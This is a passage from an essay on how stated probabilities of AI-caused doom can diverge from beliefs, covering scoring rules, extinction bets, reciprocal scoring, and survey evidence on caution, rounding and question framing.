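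The underlying difficulty is that an interval's two ends can vary independently. If no forecast is to score better than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, a forecast that scores better in one case must score worse in the other. All forecasts then fall on a single line, from those that score best if the event happens to those that score best if it doesn't. Single probabilities fit on this line, but intervals vary in two ways, so they can't all fit unless some get the same scores or the score jumps between nearly identical intervals.

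An organiser can still elicit one end of a forecaster's range at a time. Seidenfeld and colleagues add a penalty of 1 to the Brier score whenever the event fails to happen. The expected loss becomes 1 + r² − 2pr, which is greatest at the lowest probability in the range, so a maxmin forecaster reports the lower end, l. If the penalty applies when the event does happen, she reports the upper end, u. A forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% would therefore say "2%" under the first rule and "20%" under the second, while a person with a single credence would give the same answer under both.

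Adding the two scores together removes the incentive to report honestly. Someone with no idea of the probability, whose honest range is 0 to 100%, always loses 2 if she reports that range but only 1.5 if she answers "50%" for both ends. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the second score only to break ties on the first. This makes honest intervals optimal for maxmin forecasters, but money can't reproduce this ranking of the scores, because a large enough payment for the second would normally make up for a small loss on the first. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, have since proposed a way round the impossibility that uses randomised scores.

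### Extinction cancels the score

All these rules assume that someone will be alive to apply them. If doom means human extinction, the forecaster is never penalized for reporting too low a number. Under the Brier score, she is penalized only if humanity survives, so her expected penalty is (1 − p)r², where p is the probability she believes and r is the one she reports. This is smallest at r = 0 for any p below 100%. If she cares only about scores she lives to see, she should report zero even if she considers extinction nearly certain.

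Reputation has the same asymmetry, because a forecaster who says "90% by 2030" will have to explain herself if humanity survives to 2030, while no one would be left to criticize her for saying 1% if extinction happened. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises this as a possible reason people with experience of forecasting tournaments might give low numbers. The problem is smaller for catastrophes that leave survivors, though a forecaster may still have to wait decades for her score.

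Organisers could score forecasts about the next few years and give more weight to the doom probabilities of whoever does best. This works only if skill at short-term questions carries over to forecasting doom. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

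### Bets with payment in advance

People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

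If Yudkowsky was right, he at least had $100 to spend first. How likely does someone in his position have to think doom is for the deal to be attractive? Suppose he has no other way to borrow and that, if he were sure of surviving, he would regard $100 now as worth 100(1 + d)¹³ dollars in 2030, where d measures his impatience. He gains from the bet if

200(1 − p) < 100(1 + d)¹³.

| Annual impatience d | The bet is attractive if p is above |
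|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

An observer learns very little about p without knowing how impatient the bettor is. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles over the term of the bet.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan. His point is stronger than it looks, because extinction would cancel a bank debt too. A person who can borrow $100 at a real rate of 4% will owe about $167 in 2030, compared with $200 under the bet. The bank loan is cheaper whatever he believes about AI, so if he chooses the bet, he must have some other motive.

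Yudkowsky asked to bet with Caplan on the end of the world because, he said, he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck. Yudkowsky had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky emphasised that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability that the world would end.

A larger bet followed in 2024. Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities who put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million, transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were still alive at the end of 2027. He had told Grilo that AI with general human-level abilities was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo (2024) calculated in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that money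 in the stock market might grow by about 20% in real terms over the period, so he needed at least a 60% chance of receiving the full payment to match that return.

For Colbourn, the terms amounted to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. Commenters objected that he could get a cheaper loan. He replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10%. He added that his major motivation was to signal how seriously he took the risk. He thought the campaign needed the money now and hoped the publicity would persuade others. His acceptance is good evidence that he is worried. It is much weaker evidence of whether his probability is 50% or 90%, because someone who values the publicity might accept the same terms at either.

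Without collateral, the optimist has to trust that the pessimist, who expects the world to end, will save enough to repay him. But if the pessimist puts up the full repayment as collateral, he has no extra money to spend before doom and gains nothing from being right.

Caution can also lead someone to refuse both sides of this bet. Doom cancels the pessimist's debt, so a maxmin chooser evaluates the pessimist's side at the lowest probability of doom in her range. Suppose her range is 30% to 70%, she is not impatient, and her break-even probability is 50%. She refuses the pessimist's side, which she evaluates at 30%, and the optimist's side, which she evaluates at 70%. Yet under the Brier score she would report 50%.

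In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) paid Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030 if the world survives. He wrote that he had never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and argued that people who took such a view seriously would do so. This argument has some force against a person who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, although she may care more about preventing it or keeping her promises than about spending money. It has little force against someone who says "20%", because she could find Caplan's terms a bad deal whether she sincerely believes that number or chose it from the top of her range.

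### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring scores people's predictions against other people's forecasts, so the organiser doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle in time, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended it for existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer their predictions are to that median.

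When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, each one's best strategy depends on what she expects the others to do. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only her own answer. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win the prize.

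The method can still reward answers that people don't believe. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic can expect a better score by matching their optimism. She can also expect a better score by ignoring an obscure article she has read if she thinks the other group missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a bias, and that large groups rarely miss anything useful. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. They suggest keeping forecasters anonymous to discourage collusion, and holding contests for the best explanations to discourage laziness.

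They also ran an experiment in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes under the Brier score. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in an earlier tournament. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the Brier and reciprocal groups had almost identical medians, −0.53 and −0.52, and both did better than the control group's −0.34. The Brier group did slightly better on a second measure, which used participants' full probability distributions.

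These results show that people make an effort when their reward depends on matching good forecasters. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes under the Brier score, on questions that would be answered within weeks. Anyone trying to match them was therefore indirectly trying to match reality. When forecasters predict each other's probabilities of extinction, none of them is scored against the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, classes reciprocal scoring as a form of output agreement, in which people earn rewards for giving matching answers.

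A group can agree on a cautious number as easily as on any other. Suppose every member has a range of 2% to 20% and, if unpaid, would say "15.5%" as a warning. Each expects the other group's median to be 15.5%, reports that figure and collects the full reward. A track record on elections or oil prices does not rule this out, because people have little reason to issue warnings on those questions.

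A reward for being close to the average forecast hides differences in caution between members. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and being close to the average forecast, and who reports a weighted average of the two. In a group with equal numbers of forecasters like the engineer, who prefers to say "15.5%", and the scientist, who prefers "6.5%", the average is 11%. If the reward counts twice as much as their own preference, the average stays the same, but the engineer now says "12.5%" and the scientist "9.5%". They appear to have nearly settled a disagreement about AI, even though they have exchanged no evidence.

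The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had about 170 participants, both superforecasters and subject specialists. For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants could also earn money for arguments that persuaded others. How these rewards affect a stated p(doom) depends on which answer earns them. If a forecaster gives her own probability and separately earns money by predicting other people's, her own number can be as cautious as it would be in an unpaid survey. If the money depends on how close her own number is to theirs, she has a reason to give the number she expects them to give.

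## Do people report the cautious end of their range?

If the caution hypothesis is right, people who have a range of probabilities for a feared event, and who see their answer as a warning, should report a number from the upper half of that range. Testing this requires both the number and the range, which a survey of older Americans about dementia collected. Most of the other evidence comes from choices and prices, which show how people act when probabilities are uncertain but are only indirect evidence of what they would say.

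### First a number, then a range

For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added questions about dementia to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans aged 50 and over. None of their respondents had a diagnosis of dementia or lived in a nursing home. Interviewers asked each person for the percent chance that they would develop dementia, and then whether the answer was exact or rounded. Anyone who had rounded or approximated could replace their answer with an exact number or a range, such as "less than 20 percent" or "between 30 and 40 percent".

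Of the 1,255 respondents analysed, 34.8% said their first number was exact and 14.3% replaced it with another single number. Another 46.5% had no single probability, and most of them gave a range. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and about a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. Few people had volunteered a range at the start, so an ordinary survey would have treated nearly all of them as having a single credence.

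People seem to have ranges because they lack information. Interviewers asked some of the same people about their chance of entering a nursing home, and 46% had no single probability for that either. The share fell to 25% when interviewers told them to suppose they would develop dementia, and to 27% when told to suppose they would not. More educated people were more likely to have a range, and measured cognitive ability made no significant difference, so trouble with percentages probably doesn't explain the ranges.

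People can therefore have a range and still give a single number when a survey asks for one. The next question is where in the range that number falls.

| Position of the single number | Gave a number, then a range (442 people) | Gave a range, then a number (78 people) |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| Elsewhere inside the range | 58.1% | 74.3% |
| Outside the range | 31.0% | 9.0% |

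Few people gave the midpoint of their range, so most were not simply averaging its two ends. But nearly a third of the larger group first gave a number outside the range they later gave, and about half of those numbers were more than ten points outside it. The hypothesis assumes that a person has a range in mind and picks a number from it, but many of these people seem to have given a quick answer and worked out a range only when asked. Giustinelli and colleagues interpret the first answer similarly, as a hasty and possibly mistaken measure of what the person believes.

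The 78 people who began with a range are more like the doom forecaster, because they already had a range in mind when the interviewer pressed them for a single number. Nine in ten gave a number inside that range. But the comparison doesn't separate numbers above the midpoint from numbers below it, so it can't show whether people were being cautious.

Averages for the larger group give some idea of the direction. The mean first answer was 34.8%, and the ranges ran on average from 15.6% to 45.8%. The weight on the upper end that would produce this answer is

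(34.8 − 15.6) / (45.8 − 15.6) ≈ 0.64.

The mean answer was about four points above the midpoint of the average range, 30.7%. If dementia is a loss to guard against, this looks like a pessimism weight of 0.64, which is moderately cautious.

That figure is weak evidence of caution. The three means come from slightly different sets of people, and a ratio of averages can differ greatly from the average of individual ratios. Suppose one person has a range of 0% to 80% and answers 60%, while another has a range of 10% to 20% and answers 10%. Their individual weights on the upper end are 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375. Calculating the weight from their mean answer and mean bounds instead gives 0.67, because the person with the wider range has more influence on the result.

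A more serious problem is that people who gave no range, and so had no upper end to lean towards, shifted in the same way. Their average fell 3.5 points, from 37.2% to 33.7%, when they replaced a rounded number with another single number. If first answers are about 3.5 points too high for some reason that affects everyone who rounds, subtracting that amount from the mean answer of the people with ranges gives a weight of 0.52, which is almost no lean in either direction. This correction is crude, but it shows that little of the 0.64 needs to come from caution.

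Giustinelli and colleagues also found that people's first answers about dementia were too high when their later probability was small and too low when it was large. People who settled on a single figure of 20% had first said 24.6% on average, and those who settled on 80% had first said 62.1%. People who gave a range of 20% to 30% had first said 29.7% on average, close to the top, while those who gave a range of 70% to 80% had first said 72.5%, close to the bottom. Some of these averages rest on only a handful of people, but the pattern fits a general pull towards 50% better than a fear of underestimating dementia, which should have raised the high answers as well as the low ones.

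The way people described their ranges may also have exaggerated the effect. Half of the ranges started at zero, and one of the interviewer's examples was "less than 20 percent". Someone who first says "15%" and then "less than 20 percent" seems to have chosen a point three-quarters of the way up a range of 0 to 20%, even though she may never have thought 1% or 2% was reasonable.

People with ranges gave higher first answers on average than people who called their number exact, whose mean was 25.5%. But more than a third of the exact answers were zero. Without the zeros in either group, the means are about 37% for people with ranges and 39% for people with exact answers, so the difference that suggested caution disappears.

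### Choosing where to live

In the dementia survey, people had to supply their own ranges. An experimenter can avoid that problem by telling everyone what the range is.

In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked 646 adults recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine having to move to one of two areas where pollution caused nerve disease. Participants learned that two scientific studies had arrived at different risks for Area A, while Area B had a single known risk. A computer then adjusted the risk in Area B until each participant found the two areas equally attractive.

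Someone who trusts both studies equally should match Area A with a risk halfway between their estimates. When the estimates were 150 and 200 cases per million, the halfway point was 175, the median answer was also 175, and the mean was 178. When the estimates were 110 and 240, the halfway point was still 175, but the median was 180 and the mean was 191. Thirteen of the 58 people in that group matched Area A with a known risk of 240, the higher estimate, as if they gave the lower one no weight.

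These people had all read the lower figure first. Other groups read the higher one first, and some learned which study was more recent.

| Order of the two figures | Told which study was later? | People | Mean matching risk | Implied weight on the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 191 | 0.62 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 170 | 0.46 |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 94 | 197 | 0.67 |
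| 240, then 110 | Yes | 74 | 159 | 0.38 |

People seemed pessimistic when they saw the figures in one order and optimistic when the order was reversed, because they gave more weight to whichever figure came last. They did this even when told that the order had no meaning. When the order did have a meaning, this was partly sensible, since later research may be better. Counting both orders equally, people leaned only slightly towards the more alarming study, giving the higher figure a weight of about 0.54 without dates and 0.53 with them.

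A separate comparison suggests that this remaining lean is real. All participants learned that studies of a lymph cancer risk averaged 130 cases per million. One group heard that individual results ran from 125 to 155, and another heard 105 to 135. Both ranges were 30 cases wide, but the mean answer was significantly higher in the first group, whose highest result was much further above the average. The second group's mean answer was 130.4, almost exactly the average. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that people feared the worst case and did not simply dislike disagreement between studies.

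Most people were not especially cautious. The median answer stayed at or near the average in almost every version, and a minority moved the mean with extreme answers. In the four groups that read about nerve disease without dates, 25 of 172 people matched Area A with one of the two studies' figures and ignored the other study. If p(doom) works the same way, caution would explain some of the highest and lowest numbers but not much about a typical respondent's answer.

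It is still unclear whether these people believed that Area A was more dangerous or avoided it only because they could not be sure. Viscusi and Magat (1992), in *Bayesian Decisions with Ambiguous Belief Aversion*, also used a sample of 646 adults and found that aversion increased with the distance between the risk figures, but at a decreasing rate. They noted that an explanation based on probabilities and one based on preferences would both fit their results.

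The reason lies in how the method infers a belief. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, explained it for a similar survey about cancer from air pollution. Let U be the value a person places on staying healthy, V the value she places on having cancer, S the probability of cancer she believes she faces in the uncertain area, and R the known probability she finds equally bad. If she has one credence, then

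(1 − S)U + SV = (1 − R)U + RV.

Rearranging gives (S − R)(U − V) = 0. As long as she prefers being healthy, R must equal S, so the known risk she picks matches her belief whatever her values are.

If she instead has a range from l to u and follows alpha-maxmin, she will pick a known risk of αu + (1 − α)l, the same number she uses when weighing a precaution. With figures of 110 and 240 and a pessimism weight (α) of 0.62, that is about 191. A researcher who assumes she has a single credence will record 191 as her belief, even if she would say she leans towards neither study.

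In the air pollution survey, Viscusi and colleagues found that people gave too much weight to the higher of the two figures, particularly when the experts disagreed. This happened whether the figures came from government scientists, from scientists employed by the polluting industry, or from one of each. An industry has a motive to understate the harm it does, so a person could reasonably discount a low industry figure without being cautious. But distrust of industry can't explain the result when government scientists supplied both figures.

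Smokers gave less weight to the higher figure than non-smokers did. People who accept a large risk to their health may well be less cautious about other risks, which would make this a difference in attitude. Smokers may also have learned to doubt health warnings, which would make it a difference in belief. We can't distinguish these explanations using the choice people faced.

### Forecasts of a warmer climate

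People who state a forecast may treat conflicting experts differently from people who choose where to live. In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, Cameron (2002) asked 608 college students to predict the average local temperature for the years 2011 to 2020. They first saw past temperatures, which had averaged 63.5°F over the most recent decade. They gave a best guess and a range, from low to high, that they thought had only a 5% chance of missing the true average. They then saw forecasts that the survey attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, and guessed again. Cameron randomly varied these forecasts, in sixteen combinations, to estimate how much each one influenced the students.

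An ideal learner would average her own forecast and the two outside ones, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty. The students did not follow that rule, but on average they were not alarmist learners either. Cameron used this term for people who overreact to outside information by giving one source, or both together, a weight greater than one.

Despite this null result, students could have leaned towards the warmer forecast without overreacting in Cameron's sense. Her test measured how strongly they reacted to the sources, whereas Viscusi and colleagues measured how much people favoured the more frightening of two figures. Cameron's students also predicted temperatures rather than probabilities of harm, though most probably understood that higher meant worse.

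When the experts' forecasts were far apart, Cameron's students gave more weight to their own earlier guesses instead of moving to the pessimistic end of the experts' range. Cameron called this ambiguity aversion, but it differs from the preference for known probabilities that Ellsberg described. People who hear experts disagree about AI might also stay closer to their earlier guesses. Their estimates would then remain far apart even though no one had chosen a number out of caution.

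How experts express their uncertainty can also matter. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012), an experiment that compared imprecise advice with conflicting advice, concluded that people can treat the same set of probabilities differently in different contexts. A listener may respond differently to a group of experts who all say "between 2% and 20%" than to a pair who say "2%" and "20%", even though the two ends are the same. A pessimism weight from a survey about pollution or dementia is therefore a poor guide to the weight the same person would use for AI.

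### What insurers charge

Insurers price uncertain dangers. They lose money on a policy if the disaster happens, so caution should push the price towards the upper end of the range.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed three groups of insurance professionals about the prices they would charge. Actuaries calculate premiums, underwriters decide which risks to accept and on what terms, and reinsurers sell insurance to other insurers. All three groups were averse to ambiguity as well as to ordinary risk.

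Laure Cabantous and colleagues found a similar result in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), which compared two kinds of ambiguity. American insurers set prices for cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires, given either a precise probability, a range that experts agreed on, or precise figures from experts who disagreed. The insurers charged more in both ambiguous cases than when they had a precise probability. They tended to charge more for flood and hurricane cover when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a range, but less for fire cover.

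To illustrate such a premium, suppose a $100,000 house has a known 1% chance of burning down in a year, so the expected claim is $1,000. If the insurer instead knows only that the probability is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and has a pessimism weight of 0.75, it acts as if the probability were 1.25% and needs $1,250 to cover the expected claim. This caution affects the price, but nobody has asked the underwriter for a probability, and she may still think 1% is the best estimate and say so to a colleague.

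An insurer could also charge more without any aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the company covers 10,000 such houses, and fires break out independently. If the chance of a fire is known to be 1%, it should expect about 100 claims, and the actual number will rarely differ by more than 20 or so. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, it should prepare for either about 50 claims or about 150. The average is the same, but an error in the probability affects every policy. A company that dislikes large losses therefore has a reason to charge more, even if it assigns definite odds to the two possibilities.

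The general public reacts similarly to uncertain hazards. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, found that households overvalued avoiding several poorly understood threats in drinking water, including traces of prescription drugs, the weedkiller atrazine, and BPA, a chemical in some plastic bottles. This again concerns what people would give up to be safe, and someone can pay a great deal to avoid a danger she considers improbable.

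### People who prefer unknown odds

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who act more cautiously when a probability is uncertain. But direct measurements of attitudes to ambiguity show that many people act less cautiously in that situation, especially when they stand to lose something.

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues measured attitudes to unknown chances in a representative sample of Americans for *Estimating Ambiguity Preferences and Perceptions in Multiple Prior Models* (2015). People chose between bets with known chances and bets with unknown ones. When they could win money, they tended to avoid the unknown bet if their chances were moderate or good, and to prefer it if winning was unlikely. They also tended to prefer the unknown bet when they could only lose.

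*Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018) describes experiments with more than 500 participants. They showed the usual aversion to ambiguity when moderately likely gains were at stake. In most of the other conditions, which involved losses or low probabilities, they either didn't mind ambiguity or sought it out. The researchers concluded that ambiguity aversion was the exception.

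These findings are a problem for anyone who infers from Ellsberg's urn that people will lean towards the pessimistic end of their range for AI catastrophe. Doom is a loss, and many people consider it unlikely. Suppose the forecaster with a range of 2% to 20% seeks ambiguity slightly when facing losses, so that her pessimism weight is 0.4. Her weight for a precaution is then

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%,

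which is below the midpoint of 11%. If she reported that weight, her number would be lower because of her attitude to ambiguity.

Dimmock and colleagues also found that people can prefer unknown odds when winning is unlikely even if their attitude to unknown odds is fixed. Alpha-maxmin described choices about gains well with a single pessimism weight, as long as the ranges could be lopsided, like the range for each colour in the ten-colour urn.

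However, laboratory losses are a poor model of extinction. Experimenters can't ethically threaten anyone with serious harm, so participants usually risk a modest amount of money that the experimenter gave them. Someone who enjoys a small gamble with unknown odds may feel differently about a gamble with everyone's lives. The insurers considered much larger losses and were averse to ambiguity, but they were also professionals setting prices for a company, so the size of the losses may not be what made them cautious.

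### When one mistake is worse than the other

The size of the loss may affect a stated probability even when ambiguity does not. In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994), the psychologist Elke Weber argued that people often give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities because overestimating and underestimating have unequal consequences. Someone who underestimates the chance of a flood may lose her house, while someone who overestimates it may only waste money on sandbags. It can therefore be sensible to act on a number higher than one's best estimate.

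This gives the doom forecaster a reason to report a high number without any aversion to ambiguity. Suppose she is willing to assign odds to the different probabilities in her range, and that each point of understatement costs three times as much as each point of overstatement. If she raises her answer slightly, she saves three units whenever the right probability is above it and loses one unit whenever it is below. She should keep raising it until

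3 × (chance that the right figure is higher) = 1 × (chance that it is lower).

The two sides are equal when she thinks her answer has a one-in-four chance of being too low. If she considers every probability from 2% to 20% equally plausible, that answer is 15.5%.

The maxmin forecaster described earlier, who had the same penalties for error, gave the same answer because she looked only at the worst case. The forecaster who assigns odds averages over all the possibilities, as a conventional decision theorist would recommend. Their answers differ if the evidence favours the lower end of the range. If the forecaster who assigns odds thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the right figure is below 8%, she answers "8%", while the maxmin forecaster still answers "15.5%".

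In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn tested whether the severity of an event affects estimates of its probability. They varied how bad the event would be and showed participants a picture that displayed its probability objectively, so everyone who saw the picture had the same evidence. Participants gave higher estimates when the outcome was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral, but only if people could control the event.

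This is the clearest evidence that fear of a bad outcome can raise a stated probability, because participants gave an estimate rather than choosing a price or a place to live. The role of control supports Weber's explanation. An inflated estimate is useful only if it leads someone to take precautions, so people have little reason to inflate the probability of an outcome nobody can prevent. If bad outcomes simply felt more likely, the effect should have appeared whether or not they could be prevented.

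People can show the severity effect without having a range of probabilities in mind. In the experiment, the picture fixed the correct answer, and participants were uncertain only about how well they had judged it. A high p(doom) could come from the same process in someone who has never considered a range. The experiment also suggests distinguishing people by whether they think warnings can still change what governments and companies do, since only people who think so have a reason to exaggerate. A very high number is therefore harder to dismiss as caution when it comes from someone who sees no way to prevent disaster.

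Laboratory estimates are brief and nobody's reputation depends on them, but weather forecasters give probabilities to the public every day, and their audience finds out what happened. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the American Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers blame the forecaster when they get wet without warning but rarely complain when they carry an umbrella for nothing. The US National Weather Service, which faces less commercial pressure, showed less of this bias.

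The forecasters had good models and long records, so they were not reporting the top of a wide range when they overstated the chance of rain by about 15 points. They overstated it because they judged that this would annoy the audience less than understating it.

Viewers can also correct for caution in rain forecasts. After a few hundred forecasts, a regular viewer could learn that it rains about 5% of the time when this channel forecasts "20%", and decide for herself whether to take an umbrella. She wouldn't need to know the forecaster's motives or beliefs. Nobody can correct a person's "20%" for AI doom this way, because there is no series of past catastrophes to compare it with.

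## What else pulls stated probabilities away from beliefs?

A stated probability of doom can be higher than the speaker's belief even if she isn't being cautious. She may not know how to turn what she knows into a number, or she may round the number she has. The wording of the question may also affect her answer. She may treat other people's views as evidence, or want to influence their decisions. Most of these causes would raise a low number, as caution would, so a surprisingly high average for AI doom is weak evidence for any one of them. They differ in how they affect high numbers and in what would remove them.

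### Drifting towards 50%

People who find a probability hard to work out tend to give an answer too close to 50%. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, linked this to people's doubts about their own reasoning. In one experiment, participants knew how many red and blue balls were in each of two bags and how likely a computer was to pick each bag. The computer picked one and showed them one or more balls drawn from it, which gave them enough information to calculate the probability that the balls came from bag A. Participants estimated this probability and then said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of theirs. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty.

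Participants reported some doubt about 93% of their estimates. The more doubt they had, the more they overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. When Enke and Graeber made the task harder, for example by replacing the known percentages with arithmetic problems, participants became less sure and their estimates moved further towards the middle.

In their model, a person's average answer is

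λp + (1 − λ)d,

where p is the answer that perfect reasoning would give her, d is the answer she would give without thinking, and λ is the weight she puts on her reasoning. Suppose λ is 0.9 and d is 50%. A forecaster who should say 2% then says 6.8%, and one who should say 98% says 93.2%. Even a slight pull towards 50% more than triples the lower number.

The starting point d does not have to be 50%. Enke and Graeber mention earlier research in which people's estimates started from one divided by the number of possible outcomes. If a survey asks people to divide 100% among five futures, from extremely good to extremely bad, answers would be pulled towards 20%, and the forecaster who should say 2% would say 3.8%. Dividing the other futures into more or fewer categories would therefore change her answer, which would not happen if she were only being cautious about the worst one.

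In choices about winning and losing money, participants who doubted their own valuations tended to treat both unlikely gains and unlikely losses as more probable than they were. A cautious person should treat unlikely losses as more probable than they are, but unlikely gains as less probable.

How much of this applies to AI doom is harder to say, because the b

ags had a correct answer and doom has no agreed one. Enke and Graeber asked people whether they had used their information well, while someone estimating doom may worry more that the information is missing. In their closest comparison, they asked 1,000 people for the chance that a $100 investment in the American stock market would be worth less than a given amount a year later. Those with more doubt again gave answers closer to 50%, relative to how often such returns had occurred. AI doom has no historical record that could show which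 estimates are too close to 50%.

Some people answer "50" without meaning a probability. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys in which suspiciously many people had put the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, at exactly 50%. They concluded that these people were using "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. The excess disappeared when people chose from a scale with the possible answers printed on it.

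A few such answers can badly distort an average. If 90 people believe the chance of doom is 5% and say so, and ten say "50%" because they have no idea, the mean is 9.5% while the median is still 5%. A follow-up question could identify the ten. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether their number was a good estimate or they did not know.

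### Rounding

Most people give probabilities in multiples of 5 or 10. Rounding 11% to 10% changes the answer little, but people can also give a round number when their belief is very vague. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, found a way to detect such vague beliefs in an American survey that asked about the stock market, future income and Social Security benefits.

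The survey's respondents first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and then the chance that the true value would exceed various thresholds. Suppose one of them says that $1,000 in the stock market will be worth between $950 and $1,100 in a year. Since her lowest possible value is $950, she should put the chance that it will be worth more than $900 close to 100%. If she says 60%, her answer is about 40 points below what her range implies, so it can't be a precise belief.

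Gouret used this kind of inconsistency to conclude that, on all three questions, more than half of the answers of 50% were grossly rounded, as were many of the other multiples of ten. He had to allow for people who use "lowest possible" loosely. In earlier research he cites, interviewers asked some respondents for the chance that their income would fall below the figure they had just called the lowest possible, and the median answer was 20%. A forecaster who gives a range of 2% to 20% for AI doom may also think the right figure could easily lie outside it.

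Rounding inflates tiny probabilities on average because answers can rise much further than they can fall. Suppose 100 people all think the chance of extinction is 0.01%. If 80 round down to zero and 20 say "1%" because zero sounds like a claim that extinction is impossible, the mean answer is 0.2%, twenty times what each of them believes. Asking the question may inflate answers further. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post by the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about them.

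Rounding can also create differences between survey medians. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction from AI was 5%, while the median for an existential catastrophe caused specifically by people's failure to control AI was 10%. Different respondents answered the two questions. If the middle respondents were near the boundary between those who answered "5%" and those who answered "10%", a handful of answers could have moved the median from one to the other.

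Caution may still affect which way someone rounds. A person who believes 7% could say "5%" or "10%", and might choose 10% for fear of understating the danger. If so, she should say 7% when asked for an exact figure. If she was instead reporting the top of a wide range out of caution, asking for an exact figure should barely change her answer.

### Percentages or odds?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that the public gave very different probabilities of extinction depending on how it asked. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning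 (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median when people gave a percentage | Median when people gave odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The answer for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Caution is a poor explanation for this, because a person whose range runs from 1 in 30 million to 2% and who reports the alarming end out of caution should say "2%" in the first survey and "1 in 50" in the second.

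Part of the explanation may be that people react differently to equivalent numbers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". Someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore choose "1%" on a percentage scale and much longer odds on an odds scale. This explains the direction of the change but hardly its size.

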